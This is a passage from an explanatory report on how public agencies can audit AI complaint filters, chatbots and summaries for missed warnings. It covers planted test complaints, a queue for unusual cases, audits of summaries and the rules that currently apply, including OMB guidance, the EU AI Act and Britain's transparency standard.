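However, the eight low-scoring tips are the filter's worst errors, and a whistleblower's unusual report could well be among them. An agency could read 100 tips from each group and weight the results by group size, but it would still have only about a one in ten chance of reading any particular low-scoring tip.

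### Planting test complaints

Random sampling also misses people who gave up while talking to a chatbot, because they left no complaint to sample. To check the whole path, an agency can submit test complaints through the ordinary channels and see whether they reach the right destination. Suppose it submits 50 test complaints about a fault. The chatbot allows 40 to be filed, and 20 of those reach the right analyst. The agency has then measured two of the shares in the earlier formula, since 80% of the complaints were not deflected and 50% of those filed were put in the right category.

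With only 50 test complaints, the true share not deflected could be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. But planting complaints lets an office test for dangers that are too rare to sample. For example, an office that receives two real reports of carbon monoxide a year could plant 50 test reports.

The agency could also submit test complaints that give the same facts in formal English, in halting English and in another language, and compare how they are handled. Harris, of Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, warns that rigid automated systems at financial firms might filter out complex cases or miss signs that a customer is vulnerable. The agency could add test complaints that are complex and others that contain signs of vulnerability.

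Planted complaints take time to write and can waste the time of staff who investigate them. Somebody outside the complaints team has to keep a list of them, stop any that would send out an emergency crew, and remove them from published totals. The agency should also hide the list from whoever maintains the filter, or it may end up testing how well the filter recognizes planted complaints.

Employees who write test complaints tend to describe the problem clearly, and they persist when a member of the public might give up. They can also plant only faults they have thought of. Old complaints that an agency mishandled are a good source of realistic tests. For instance, NHTSA could change the names and dates in the 2003 report of a knee hitting the keys of a Saturn Ion and check whether it now reaches someone who understands ignition switches.

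### A queue for unusual cases

To look for unexpected faults, an agency can set up a queue for complaints that fit no category well. A model can fill the queue with complaints that differ greatly in meaning from every existing group, and someone who knows the service can read them each day.

The New York hospital study illustrates the work involved. In a second experiment, using nine months of past data, health officials rated each day's top five clusters from two versions of the system. One version stayed fixed. Every two weeks, the other used the officials' ratings to update its lists of topics to watch for and topics to ignore. The updated version found 49 highly relevant clusters, compared with 32 for the fixed version. It also showed officials three clusters like those they had dismissed, while the fixed version showed them 78.

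Even with this feedback, only about one in 27 of the displayed clusters was highly relevant. Nobles and colleagues expect the daily reading to take a few minutes unless something needs investigating, which is little time to spend for an early look at a new problem. A complaints office would need to see single reports as well as clusters, so its queue would probably be longer.

A system that ignores a topic can hide new causes of familiar events. A health department has good reason to dismiss traffic accidents, but if its system no longer showed them, staff would not see that several of the cars had the same faulty switch. New faults can also look ordinary. Drivers with that switch reported that their engines had stalled. And if hospitals or neighbourhoods use different words for the same problem, the system may split the complaints into clusters too small to notice.

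The size of the queue is also worth watching. According to Jones and colleagues, the number of active warnings in NHTSA's "Other or Unknown" category began to rise sharply around 2015. Most of them described failures that involved several parts of a car, such as sensors, software and displays. The increase was a sign that NHTSA needed to revise its categories, which dated from a time when faults usually belonged to one part.

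### Keeping the original text within reach

All these checks require the agency to keep what people wrote. Each summary should link to the complaints behind it, ideally with a link for each sentence, so that readers can check its claims. Some regulators have begun to build systems that make this easier. The DRCF, a forum of British digital regulators, describes one member that uses a model to process forms and their attachments. The system first searches an index of approved documents and bases the model's answer on what it finds.

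Links from a summary to the original complaints are easy to create, but complaints contain private details, so the agency has to control who can open them and decide how long to keep them. The links also don't help readers find what the summary omits, because they show only where each sentence came from.

An agency should record the reasons for its decisions along with the text of each complaint. In late 2013, NHTSA's advanced screeners gave no justification for 57% of the complaints they decided not to pursue, so a later reader could not tell whether they had dismissed a complaint for good reason or run out of time. Majumder and colleagues had the same problem with the tipline, whose records did not explain why officers had sent each tip where they did.

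Outsiders can check an agency's work only if it publishes the original texts. Cobalt Intelligence's *CFPB pulls 3M complaint narratives*, from a newsletter for lenders, reports an announcement by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau that it will remove the published texts of complaints. About 3.8 million of the 17.2 million complaints in its database include a text. The texts were still available on 22 August 2026, and the bureau had not set a date for removing them. If it removes them, the database will still show each complaint's company, product and outcome, but researchers will no longer be able to use it to estimate how many new complaints language models write or to check whether the categories fit what people said.

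### Auditing a summary before publication

An agency can also look for omissions before it publishes a summary. Staff can calculate each complaint's coverage, the similarity measure from the study of Canada's consultation, and read the complaints with the lowest scores. If they find a point that belongs in the summary, they can add it and recalculate the scores. Mahajan has released an open-source tool for this purpose, the Co-creation Provenance Lab. Computing costs little, so the main expense is the time spent reading.

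Mahajan's audit excludes responses that were in French, very short, nearly identical to others or apparently off topic, which he removed before calculating any scores. His results therefore can't show how well the official summaries represented people who wrote in French, an official language of the country. A complaints office that filtered its data the same way might remove "boiler smells funny, kids have headaches" for being too short and still report excellent coverage, because the score would include only the remaining complaints.

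An official under pressure to raise the score could also paste in quotations instead of improving the summary, since even randomly chosen responses tended to score higher than the official sentences. Those quotations might tell a minister less than a plain explanation would.

### Comparing complaints with other evidence

Every check described so far starts with people who contacted the agency or with tests its staff devised. To find out about people who never complained, an agency needs a source that doesn't depend on complaints. Suppose a city inspects randomly chosen buildings and finds 50 serious faults, ten of which are already in its complaint records. This suggests that about 20% of such faults reach the records. If the records contain 300 serious faults, the city probably has about 1,500 in total, though with such a small sample the true number could be from 900 to 2,700.

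The calculation works only if inspectors choose buildings without looking at complaints and the city can match a fault in one list to the same fault in the other. Matching is often difficult. Only a small percentage of the tips to the Environmental Protection Agency named a specific facility, so Majumder and colleagues had limited ways to link them to the agency's records of violations. Random inspections are also expensive, because most find nothing. Surveys cost less and can cover problems that inspectors can't see, but people may forget what happened or decline to answer. For faults in public places, estimates based on duplicate reports are cheaper than either.

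A regulator could also search online product reviews for hazards that don't show up in its own complaints. *Identifying leading indicators of product recalls from online reviews* (2017) presents a program that searches Amazon reviews for descriptions of safety hazards. More than 85% of the reviews it flagged described a hazard, and it found more than 80% of the reviews that did. It found some of these reviews before the product was recalled. Reviews appear on Amazon immediately, whereas a report to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission took a median of 30 days to appear on the commission's website.

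Comparison is useful only if the agency follows up on it. NHTSA noticed that one manufacturer was reporting fewer incidents than similar companies, and in late 2011 or early 2012 its staff phoned to ask about inconsistencies. The agency took no enforcement action until October 2014, when the company admitted that it had left out about 1,700 claims of death or injury.

### What current rules require

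Current rules on AI in government mostly concern harm to individuals. In the United States, guidance that the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025 (memorandum M-25-21) covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before using them, assess their impact, monitor them, keep people in charge and give those affected a way to appeal. A filter for environmental tips might qualify, since discarding a report of toxic waste can endanger a neighbourhood, but an agency could argue that the filter only sorts incoming tips. The guidance does not specifically require anyone to read a sample of the discarded tips, although an agency could do so as part of its monitoring.

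The European Union's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for a list of high-risk uses. The list includes deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits and prioritizing emergency calls, but not ordinary complaint handling. Even for uses on the list, the Act can exempt a system that performs only a narrow procedural task. The examples in its preamble include classifying incoming documents and detecting duplicate applications, two of the steps at which agencies can lose a warning.

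One provision of the Act comes closer to protecting what complaints reveal. It will require developers of high-risk systems that keep learning while in use to limit biased feedback loops. The Act also requires chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to a machine, but this doesn't tell people whether the chatbot has recorded their complaint.

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments and some other public bodies to publish records of algorithmic tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about people. The English ombudsman's chatbot and Consult both have published records. Each record explains what the tool is for, how it works, who oversees it and what risks its owner has identified. An agency could use its record to publish a filter's recall, but it can complete the record without sampling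 what the filter discards.

None of these rules treats the loss of a warning as a harm in itself. A right of appeal helps people who know that an agency has decided against them. The Buckinghamshire families who had not complained had no decision to appeal, though they depended on someone seeing what Mrs E's complaint revealed. A rule to protect such families could require each agency to publish how many complaints its systems discarded each year, how many of those a person then read, and how many turned out to matter.
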